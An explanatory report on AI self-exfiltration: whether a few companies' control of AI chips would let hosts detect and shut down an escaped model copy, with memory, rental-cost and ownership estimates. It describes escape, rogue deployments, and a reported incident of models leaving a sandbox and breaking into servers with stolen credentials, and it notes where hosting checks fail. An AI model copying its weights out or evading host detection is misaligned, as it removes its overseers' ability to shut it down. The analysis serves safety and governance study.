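# How far the concentration of AI computing keeps self-exfiltration preventable

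## What self-exfiltration is and why hosting could limit it

In AI safety research, self-exfiltration means that an AI model copies its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, to machines its developer does not control. The worry is that the developer usually could not shut down a copy running on somebody else's machines. But the copy would still need hardware to run on, and a few companies own most of the hardware suited to the largest models. Those companies might notice the copy and turn it off. How much protection this gives, and for how long, depends first on what a model physically is.

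### Weights, inference and accelerators

A large language model is a file of numbers, called parameters, plus some fairly ordinary software for using them. Developers give a model's size as its number of parameters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe weights as the parameters that represent how strongly the nodes of a neural network connect to one another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, but once it stops, the file can stay unchanged on a disk for years.

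Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference. Software loads the weights into memory, takes a prompt, and does a great deal of arithmetic to produce each piece of the reply. Ordinary processors do this slowly, so developers use accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for data centers and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Bigger models need more accelerators. Small models have a few billion parameters. Some of the most advanced may have more than 5 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, and models of that size have to run in data centers.

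Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model, even without the developer's permission. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and run, and these models are called open-weight. Other developers try to keep their weights private. Weight security refers to the measures that stop weights from leaving a developer's systems, whoever tries to take them.

### Control as a matter of whose servers

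Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, tied control of a model to its location. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), he counts you as controlling a model if you can shut it down, limit who uses it, shift it to another machine or erase it. For the near future, he suggests, a good rule of thumb is to ask whether the model is running on your servers. Legal ownership doesn't help much. A company may own a model that is running on a stranger's machine and still have to contact the machine's administrator, who may be slow, or hostile, or may never answer. (Presumably "your servers" includes rented ones, as long as the developer can still do those four things.)

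Leike grants that a model under its developer's control can do damage, by accident or through misuse, but the developer can then stop it and limit further damage. Leike thought the developer would probably lose that ability permanently once the weights were on outside machines, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down.

Leike distinguished a model's ability to exfiltrate itself from its inclination to do so. A model with the ability might never try, or it might escape because its aims had diverged from its developer's or because a person told it to. He thought an escaped model's abilities would most likely go stale, since keeping up with the best models would take a great many GPUs and world-class research skill. It might instead do some kind of work, quite possibly criminal, to pay its cloud computing bills. The company renting it those computers would have a record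 of the account.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Getting out is one skill and surviving outside is another. Researchers were already measuring survival skills when Leike wrote. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, gave the bundle its name, "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. By their definition an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of these things on its own:

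- earn money, whether by freelancing or by crime online
- turn that money, or anything else it has, into more computing power
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself
- recognize that a strategy is failing and adopt another

METR deliberately left exfiltration off the list because it wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful after a leak or theft, when the model might have ready access to its weights and not need to exfiltrate them. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks. The easiest was finding a password in a file system, and the hardest was nearly as difficult as ARA itself. The agents completed only the easy tasks. The team warned that the tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models, and later replication tests have gone much further.

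The term has been used more loosely since then. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes ARA as a model deploying and propagating itself without human control, and doesn't require the model to earn money to support itself. This matters for hosting because a model that pays for its computing appears in a provider's customer records, while one that breaks into machines is detected, if at all, as an intrusion.

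Leike thought ARA skills would matter only once the weights were out, and would generally be easier for a model than exfiltration, because far more people can do such tasks than could get a model out of an AI lab. If he was right, a lack of skill will not hold back an escaped copy for long, so the obstacle would have to be the hardware and the people who run it.

### Four events that go by the same name

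People use the term "escaped" AI for at least four kinds of event, which differ in where the model's weights end up and therefore in who can shut the model down.

In self-exfiltration proper, the model copies its own weights out and the developer's switch no longer works on the copy.

Theft by outsiders also puts the weights on computers the developer doesn't control. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts unauthorized copying by "a rogue human or AI" as a risk of internal use, but treats theft by external hackers and states separately, on the grounds that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. Who did the copying matters a good deal for hosting, because a model acting alone has to find hardware. A government that steals weights may already have its own data center, in which case cloud companies' checks would not apply.

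A model can also misuse its developer's machines without its weights leaving the company. METR calls a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives the example of agents whose malware infiltrates development infrastructure and leads to uncontrolled scaling on the developer's own servers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), evaluators examined agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust, and they expected the plausible robustness to rise substantially within months. The companies could redact non-public material or quietly withdraw, so the finding rests partly on what they were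 willing to share. Scarce hardware is no barrier to a rogue deployment of this kind, because the model already runs on some of the best hardware in the world and the developer hosts it itself. The developer can still cut the power if it discovers the deployment.

An agent program can also spread without the model's weights leaving the developer's servers. An AI agent usually has two parts. The model runs on the developer's accelerators, and a much smaller program, called the scaffolding or harness, sends it prompts over the network, reads the replies and carries out the actions, often from a different machine. Kinniment and colleagues built all their agents this way. Such a program could copy itself to a thousand machines, but every copy would still depend on the developer's servers for its next step and would stop if the developer refused its requests. The developer would have to distinguish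 those requests from everyone else's, and the cutoff works only for a model that nobody else serves, which excludes open-weight models.

An incident in July 2026 showed how easily an agent's escape from its sandbox gets confused with the escape of a model's weights. OpenAI's models got out of a test environment onto the internet and used stolen credentials to break into servers of the AI startup Hugging Face, as ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) recounts. Readers of a LessWrong forum post, *but have the weights left the server*, argued about whether any weights had left too. Several replied that the machines that run a model are almost certainly separate from the ones that execute an agent's code, so breaking out of a sandbox is much easier than reaching the weights. One knew of no disclosure or other reason to think that weights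 had got out. The poster still wanted OpenAI to prove that none had. Another commenter noted that the harness might leave while the weights stayed, so an answer about the weights alone would not settle everything.

### The hosting argument as a chain

The hosting argument applies to weights that do get out. Its raw material comes from work on governing AI through hardware. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four properties that make computing power a good handle for governments. Large AI clusters are detectable, since they fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable: an owner can keep people off a physical machine, whereas restricting access to a trained model is much more difficult. Computing power is also easy to measure, and a small number of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Carried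 over to an escaped copy, the reasoning needs four conditions to hold:

1. The copy needs large hardware to run.
2. Few parties own such hardware.
3. Those parties can tell who is using it.
4. They can switch that user off, and will.

The defenders need all four to hold everywhere a copy might land. The copy needs one host where one of them fails.

Short versions of the argument often overlook who controls the data center. Nolan reasons that because very large models need data centers, their developers can more easily monitor them and turn them off. That is true in data centers the developer controls, but elsewhere the host does the monitoring and controls the switch. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, overlooks the host's control in the ABC News story. He imagines an AI system that arranges to run on an outside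 cloud, either by paying for the service or by going unnoticed by whoever does pay. "They can't unplug you," he says. In his example, OpenAI couldn't, but the cloud company could do so immediately if it knew about the system. The conditions about large hardware and few owners still hold in his scenario, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the host can tell who its customer is.

Different changes weaken different conditions. The need for large hardware weakens when developers get the same ability from fewer parameters, when ordinary devices gain memory, or when software can spread one model across many weak machines. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be only months from replicating across gadgets such as smart ovens and TV boxes, with "no centralized point to shut off". If a model can run this way, the other three conditions hardly matter, because no data center owner is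 involved. Weak models would presumably be able to do this first, and the strongest ones later, if at all.

Hosting concentration is the degree to which a few organizations own, house and operate suitable hardware. The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data center companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Analysts compare their holdings of different accelerators in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. New cloud companies, national computing programs and a market in used chips would all spread ownership, even if the manufacturing bottleneck that Sastry and colleagues describe stayed as narrow as it is today.

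Even a single owner of all the world's accelerators might know little about its customers. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a provider verifies who is renting its machines, helps only to the extent that the named account holder is the real user, and resellers and hijacked accounts make that less reliable. A host would also need to know what kind of job the customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, calls this workload classification and treats it separately from identity verification. A provider could identify a customer correctly and still not know that the job is a model stolen from someone else.

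Switching off a known user is technically easy, but a host can't be relied on to do it in time if it is out of legal reach, profits from the tenant, or acts too slowly. Replication, where a model sets up more running copies of itself, also makes shutdown harder, because with enough copies the model survives the removal of some. A takedown, meaning finding and shutting down a copy outside developer control, then has to succeed at many hosts, probably at about the same time.

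More capable models make several conditions harder to maintain at once, since they would presumably be better at earning money and at passing for ordinary customers. Leike argued that tighter security has a drawback, because only more capable models can get past it, and the ones that do escape will therefore be able to cause more harm.

### What "preventable" can mean

Calling self-exfiltration preventable may mean that no copy of the model leaves, that no copy runs for long, or that every copy can be recovered. The concentration of hosting supports these three claims to very different degrees.

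Concentrated computing does almost nothing to prevent every copy of a model from getting out. Weight security is meant to do that, and Leike wanted self-exfiltration stopped at that stage. Some specialists say even weight security can only delay an escape. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Lisa Thiergart says that no system could contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but that strong containment can give people time to find better solutions.

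Concentrated hosting could help most by keeping any copy from running for long, but this claim is hard to judge until somebody specifies how long is too long. Without that limit, a copy that a cloud provider removes after an afternoon and one that lasts six months both count as eventually stopped.

Hosting concentration does little to help meet the strictest standard, recovering every copy, because a very large model needs a data center to run but only disks to store. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after* explains that algorithms and data are stored on hard drives and copy easily, while advanced chips are physical, come from few sources, and can't be used by several people at once. Weights can be stored and copied in the same way as algorithms and data. A takedown could therefore reach every running copy and still miss a dormant one on a disk nobody knows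 about. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". That definition excludes a lone copy that its host could find and stop. It also excludes a dormant file, which isn't operating, although the problem could recur if such a file survives.

A dormant file does nothing until a person or program loads it onto suitable hardware, and then the four conditions apply again. Hosts would therefore have to keep watching for as long as any copy might survive, while hardware is likely to get cheaper and more common. Leike's point about staleness is somewhat reassuring, since newer models, including those defenders use, would have surpassed the old one, but the old model would keep all the capabilities it had when it was exfiltrated.

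## How much hardware one running copy needs

The hosting argument's first condition is that a copy needs large hardware, which depends mostly on memory. An accelerator works quickly only on numbers in its own fast memory, so the chips running a model must together hold all of its weights, with room left over for intermediate results.

### The memory estimate

The basic estimate fits on one line:

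memory = (parameters × bytes per parameter) + (working memory per session × simultaneous sessions)

Developers choose how precisely to store each parameter. Two bytes used to be normal, and one byte or half a byte is now common, which shrinks the file but reduces quality somewhat. The working memory is mostly the KV cache, a record of the text the model has already processed (the context). With the cache, the model doesn't have to process all of that text again for each new token, or word fragment, that it writes. The cache grows with the length of the context, and every simultaneous session needs its own.

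Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, calculates the memory needed to run Kimi K2.6 in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, and at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 500 GB. A session with 8,000 tokens of context adds only about 280 MB. At 128,000 tokens, a length that coding agents easily reach, a session needs about 4.5 GB, so a hundred such sessions need nearly as much memory as the weights.

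Kimi K2.6 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. Many large models share this design, called mixture of experts. It greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may use a different 32 billion parameters.

### A worked example

The leading closed developers don't publish the sizes of their models, so any example rests on outside estimates. Nolan estimates that some of these models have more than 5 trillion parameters. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a set of hardware tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, suggests something smaller. It uses Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which it places in the same size range.

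At one byte per parameter, the larger figure of 5 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 63 of them. Servers usually hold eight chips, so the model needs eight servers, with 64 chips and 5.12 TB in total. That leaves 120 GB for working memory, enough for about 26 long sessions if the model's cache grows the way Kimi K2.6's does. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 GB, so three eight-chip servers can hold the same model with 1.9 TB left over.

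The same arithmetic for other sizes gives these minimums:

| Parameters | Bytes each | Weights | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 7 (one server) | 2 (one server) |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 13 (two servers) | 4 (one server) |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | 18 (three servers) | 5 (one server) |
| 2.8 trillion | 1 | 2.8 TB | 35 (five servers) | 10 (two servers) |
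| 5 trillion | 0.5 | 2.5 TB | 32 (four servers) | 9 (two servers) |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5 TB | 63 (eight servers) | 18 (three servers) |

Real deployments need more memory than these minimums. Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3 does not fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, even though the server has roughly 1.5 TB of memory and the model would take up 1.4 TB at half a byte per parameter. Presumably the cache and supporting software need more than the roughly 0.1 TB left over, and developers often store some parts of a model at higher precision.

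These hardware minimums also assume that the model runs at normal speed. Software can keep part of the weights in a server's ordinary memory or on disk and fetch them as the chips need them, which takes fewer accelerators but is much slower. A model that is said to need a data center therefore needs one only to be useful at the speed people expect, and an escaped copy might get by at a slower pace.

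Eight servers are a lot of equipment for a household but very little for a data center. Epoch AI describes a site with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. At that ratio, the 64 H100s in those servers would draw around 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes. Sastry and colleagues point out that large AI clusters are detectable. This holds for a site with 700,000 H100s, but it helps very little in detecting a tenant who uses eight servers in somebody else's building.

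### Why the chips need fast links

When a model is too big for one chip, each chip holds only a piece of it, and the chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token. One common method splits each layer across all the chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would need 120 exchanges per token. If each exchange takes 10 microseconds, they add about a millisecond per token. If the chips are in different cities and each exchange takes 20 milliseconds, they add 2.4 seconds per token, however fast the chips are. Epoch AI treats 35 tokens per second, or about 0.03 seconds per token, as the slowest speed that users find acceptable.

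Engineers can instead give each chip or server a run of consecutive layers. Results then cross a link only when they pass from one run to the next, so the links can be slower. But a single session still has to wait for each token to pass through every run in turn, and most of the hardware sits idle unless it is serving many other sessions at the same time. Quilici and colleagues found that B200 servers ran Kimi K3 very badly this way until recently, because the software could not combine this arrangement with another standard speed-up.

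Nvidia sells whole racks of GPUs, such as the GB300, which links 72 GPUs in one high-bandwidth network so that they can rapidly share parameters, cache and intermediate results. The rack has 20.7 TB of fast memory, enough to hold four copies of the 5 TB example. Epoch AI first calculated that the slightly older GB200 rack could produce about 640,000 tokens per second from Kimi K2.6. After checking its calculation against 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.6's predecessor, it lowered the estimate to 400,000, partly because the chips spend time passing data to one another.

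Links between chips matter most to a company serving many customers cheaply. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki of earlier SemiAnalysis tests, the rack's advantage comes from its link bandwidth and shrinks with very few users, because the work then stays inside one eight-chip server. An escaped copy running few sessions would therefore lose less by lacking the best racks, but it would still need much better connections than home internet. Nolan recounts that when Zhou and Freeman's team spread a model of only 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes, it ran slowly.

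### Rental prices in 2026

Most tenants would rent such machines by the hour, and published prices vary a good deal by seller and terms. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's eight-chip H100 server at $47.757 an hour, or about $6 per chip. Smaller clouds charge less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts actual deals in mid-October at $2.74, against a median advertised price of $3.53. Newer chips cost far more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied prices in late November of $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300.

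At those rates, the 64 H100s in the worked example cost between $175 and $382 an hour, or roughly $1.5 million to $3.3 million a year. The three B300 servers cost about $260 an hour. A 1-trillion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter, squeezed onto one H100 server, costs between $22 and $48 an hour. A model with the survival skills METR described would have to pay these costs out of its own earnings. They are large for a freelancer but small for a mid-sized business or a successful ransomware gang.

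Finding available hardware may currently be harder than paying for it. Accelerators were scarce in 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how hard it was to rent a cluster. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. The median for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of listings changed over that time. The median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The shortage gives some protection, because a stranger who needs eight connected servers at short notice has to compete with other customers for them. But this protection is accidental and will last only as long as demand exceeds supply.

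### One copy, many copies and a successor

Hardware holding a single copy of the model's weights can run many sessions at once, each on a separate task. Epoch AI estimates 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack, which would be enough for about 11,000 short sessions at 35 tokens per second each. Long contexts sharply reduce that number. Epoch AI's estimate of the total output of all the world's racks of this class falls 40-fold as prompts lengthen from 8,000 tokens to 128,000.

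Tests on real workloads suggest that one copy of a large model on a good server is closer to a small company's workforce than to a single worker, because it can handle hundreds of sessions at once. Quilici and colleagues recorded their firm's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replayed them on various machines. One setup with eight B300 chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, under a load of 384 simultaneous sessions. Across their DeepSeek tests, half of the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input.

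But all 384 sessions stop if the host turns off the server. Redundancy requires copies on separate machines, preferably with separate hosts, and each copy needs enough memory for all the weights. Five independent copies of the 5-trillion-parameter model would take 40 H100 servers or 15 B300 servers.

How many copies would matter depends on what they are doing, and there is no agreed number. A few hundred sessions might be enough for fraud or hacking, though they would be a negligible share of the world's AI labor. In October 2025, Epoch AI speculatively estimated that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", each doing as much as a person on the tasks AI could already perform. The 90% confidence interval ran from 400,000 to around 300 million. An escaped copy would need its own data center to compete with that volume of work.

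Training a successor takes far more hardware than running one copy. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of when it compiled its key figures was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the 64 that would hold one copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model would need about 250 years to repeat that run. The computing power used for frontier training has also grown fivefold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest data center Epoch AI lists, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

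Hardware limits support Leike's expectation that an escaped model would become outdated. A copy with rented servers might adapt itself somewhat through fine-tuning, a little extra training on top of existing weights, because this takes far less computing than starting over. But building the next generation would require one of a handful of sites in the world.

### Larger models, larger chips

Leading models may keep growing, which would increase the hardware each copy needs, and data centers still have room for larger models. But chips are also gaining memory, and each year developers get the same ability out of fewer parameters, both of which reduce the hardware needed.

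If the unofficial model sizes are about right, memory per server has so far grown roughly as fast as models have, so one copy still needs about the same number of up-to-date servers. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, from 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it would have needed three H100 servers. A 5-trillion-parameter model needs three B300 servers, each with 3.6 times the memory of an H100 server. Model growth is uneven, though. Kimi's largest model went from 1 trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion within 2026.

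H100-equivalents, which compare chips by computing power alone, will tend to understate how fast the room for running copies is growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, the long multi-step work that agents do, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. The figures differ because the first uses a new index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), that accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which a large model needs in order to run.

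*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks and found that the price fell about 13-fold per year. Better chips explain little of that drop, since their performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest presumably comes from smaller models and more efficient software. Some of it comes from pricing. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. So the hardware needed for a given ability is probably shrinking quickly, but by less than 13-fold a year.

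Parameter counts show more directly how much models have shrunk. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science exam. In August 2025, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% with 4.2 billion parameters, less than a four-hundredth of GPT-4's listed size. This comparison overstates the progress, because small models often do better on some tests than on others. The Tencent model matched a leading model from October 2024 on GPQA Diamond, but only one from November 2023 on MMLU-Pro, a broader exam.

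Using the same data, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that run on a single high-end gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, matched the performance of frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The data end in August 2025. If the lag has held since then, a gaming PC in the second half of 2027 will run a model about as capable as the best public models of December 2026.

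A smaller model with the same ability as a stolen one would be a different model, which somebody would have to train. A stolen model with 5 trillion parameters doesn't shrink when newer models need fewer. Storing its weights less precisely can halve the file once or twice before quality suffers badly, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, also needs computing power. Falling parameter counts therefore weaken the argument that a copy would be hard to host, but they do so much faster for a given level of ability, including dangerous levels, than for any particular stolen model.

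## Who owns and houses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that the amount of hardware outside these five companies has multiplied even though its share has shrunk, and a copy that fits on eight servers needs very little of it. The concentration may therefore be weaker support than it seems for the hosting argument's claim that few parties own suitable hardware.

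### How the ownership estimates work

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so researchers have to infer ownership in stages, starting with total sales. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* estimates these totals from chip makers' revenue and average prices, and checks them against any unit counts the makers disclose.

Epoch AI next divides each maker's chips among owners. Nvidia's are the hardest to divide because they provide most of the world's AI computing power and go to many kinds of customers. Nvidia has told investors several times that large cloud companies bring in about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, so adding Meta would bring the total to roughly 60%. To split that among the five, it starts from estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, then checks them against each company's capital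 spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, as in 2024, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during a building boom. That seemed wrong, so the researchers raised Meta's share to about 13%. They also made a smaller correction for bulk discounts, because the biggest buyers seem to pay 5 to 10% less per server, which gets them 3 to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price would suggest.

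The owners of custom chips are easier to identify. Through 2025, neither Google nor Amazon seems to have sold its custom chips to outsiders, so the estimates credit every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. This is why five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing power but only about 60% of the portion that comes from Nvidia chips.

The figures could still be off by a good deal, since the 90% intervals on chip sales mostly span a factor of two. The researchers are least sure about Trainium, and their split of AMD's chips extends one firm's 2024 estimate to 2025. But an error in Nvidia's total sales would move all its customers' figures in the same direction, so comparisons between companies are more reliable than the counts. The five companies' true share might be several points above or below 71% without changing much of what follows.

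The figures also depend on what counts as owning a chip and when the chip is counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that an AI lab rents as the cloud company's, and some chips it counts as a tech company's belong partly to outside investors. A chip usually enters the total when its maker books the sale, which may be when a server assembler takes delivery, weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if chips take a quarter to install, or 12 million if they take two.

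The 71% figure stops at the end of 2025, and the evidence since then is mixed. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers outside the top five, and the top five's share of its data center revenue slipped to slightly over half. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's TPUs by Broadcom, its partner in making them, at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. But Google no longer gets all of these chips. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth directly in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks it could end up owning 10 to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026. So it's unclear whether the five have gained or lost share this year. The world's total computing power has certainly grown. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has been doubling about every nine months since 2024.

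### Buildings, tenants and courts

Owning the chips is only one kind of control over them. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the chips, the data center developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI uses the machines. In the ownership figures, all the chips there count as Oracle's. Anyone who wanted a program there shut down could contact any of these companies, but the companies would presumably differ a lot in what they could see and switch off.

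AI computing is also physically concentrated. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list hold about 4.9 million H100e between them:

| Site | Chip owner | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 |

The computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The world total has grown a little more slowly, so the biggest sites may be taking a larger share.

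Some published site totals include unfinished buildings. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that in July 2026 more than 60 large sites had about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power. But 12 million would be 27% only if the world had about 44 million H100e running in July, nearly three times the 16 million running at the end of 2025. The stock has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, so July's total was probably nearer 28 million, and 27% of that is about 7.5 million. Liang's count includes sites under construction, so the 12 million probably includes capacity that didn't exist yet.

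Epoch AI's data separate running capacity from planned capacity. Meta's Hyperion campus should reach 3.7 million H100e in 2028, but Epoch AI's table lists it at zero until its first building opens. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists a Google site in Nebraska at 199,000 H100e now and a projected 904,000.

The list has since grown to 99 sites, with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026, its sites covered 46% of deployed AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This percentage depends on how thoroughly the researchers have searched, so it doesn't measure concentration. The first edition, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, covered 13 American sites and about 15% of delivered chips. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the list had 86 sites and covered 44%.

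The researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, and they warn that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. A copy that needs only 0.1 megawatts could easily run in a building that isn't on any list.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.7 million H100e used by OpenAI and 1.2 million used by Anthropic in December 2025. Neither company owned much of the hardware it used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* names Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as the main companies they rent from. The weights of some of the world's most capable models are therefore stored in data centers that other companies run and sometimes share among several customers. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site serves both OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 are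 both listed as users of a smaller site, Lake Mariner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data center, Colossus 1, from its competitor SpaceXAI.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines and sell access to customers. These machines don't count toward the labs' totals. Epoch AI estimates that they would add roughly 25% to each, and notes that OpenAI has no operational control over the ones running its models. Jan Leike's rule of thumb for control was to ask whether a model is running on your servers. These models are not running on their developers' servers, although the developers handed them over deliberately and under contract.

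Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI used a combined 3.2 million H100e in December 2025, in addition to what OpenAI and Anthropic used. The five companies' total was 6.1 million, or about 38% of the 16 million running. The other 62% presumably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, the systems that choose posts and ads for social media, and many other kinds of work. A compute provider looking for an escaped copy of a model would have to search through all of that.

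Legal authority over the hardware is concentrated too. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. An American court can order an American cloud company to cut off a customer. It would have much less power over a foreign owner, and practically none over one in China. China's sites are smaller than America's, but still large compared with what a copy needs. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but that is still about 100,000 H100e, some 1,600 times what the worked example requires.

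A system's location doesn't settle who uses it, either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can rent many large systems remotely. Oracle serves the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly from data centers outside China. Epoch AI's table lists neither a chip owner nor a user for the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia, which had about 280,000 H100e by January 2026. In the United Arab Emirates, the Abu Dhabi company G42 owns a Stargate site that could reach 2 million H100e in 2028, so a takedown request there would go to G42.

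### How many copies the remaining hardware could run

The amount of hardware outside the five depends on both their share and the size of the world's stock:

outside hardware = world stock × (1 − share of the five)

At the end of 2025, 29% of the 16 million H100e running was 4.6 million, and 29% of the 20 million sold was 5.8 million. If a thousandth of this became available to escaped copies, through careless landlords, hijacked accounts or willing helpers, they would have 4,600 to 5,800 H100e. A model with 5 trillion parameters at one byte each needs 64 H100s, so 72 to 90 copies of it could run on those chips. The same chips could run 580 to 725 copies of a 1-trillion-parameter model compressed to fit on a single eight-chip server.

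The result is about the same for newer chips. Epoch AI counts 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as roughly 250,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), or 2.5 each. The three B300 servers that can hold the larger model contain 24 chips in total, or about 60 H100e at that rate.

A thousandth is an arbitrary and fairly generous fraction. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, renting 5,800 H100s would cost about $139 million a year, and that much unexplained spending is unlikely to go unnoticed for long. A single copy would be easier to miss, because it would use only about one part in 72,000 of the outside hardware running at the end of 2025.

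Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was added that year as in 2024. Working backward from 20 million gives 6.7 million at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2023, so perhaps 2.6 million by the end of March 2024. The five owned 63% of that, and others owned about 1 million.

| Date | World stock (H100e) | Share of the five | Outside the five (H100e) | 5-trillion-parameter copies on a thousandth of that |
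|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, sold | 2.6 million | 63% | 1 million | 15 |
| End of 2025, running | 16 million | 71% | 4.6 million | 72 |
| End of 2025, sold | 20 million | 71% | 5.8 million | 90 |
| End of 2026, sold, if the share holds | 52 million | 71% | 15 million | 235 |

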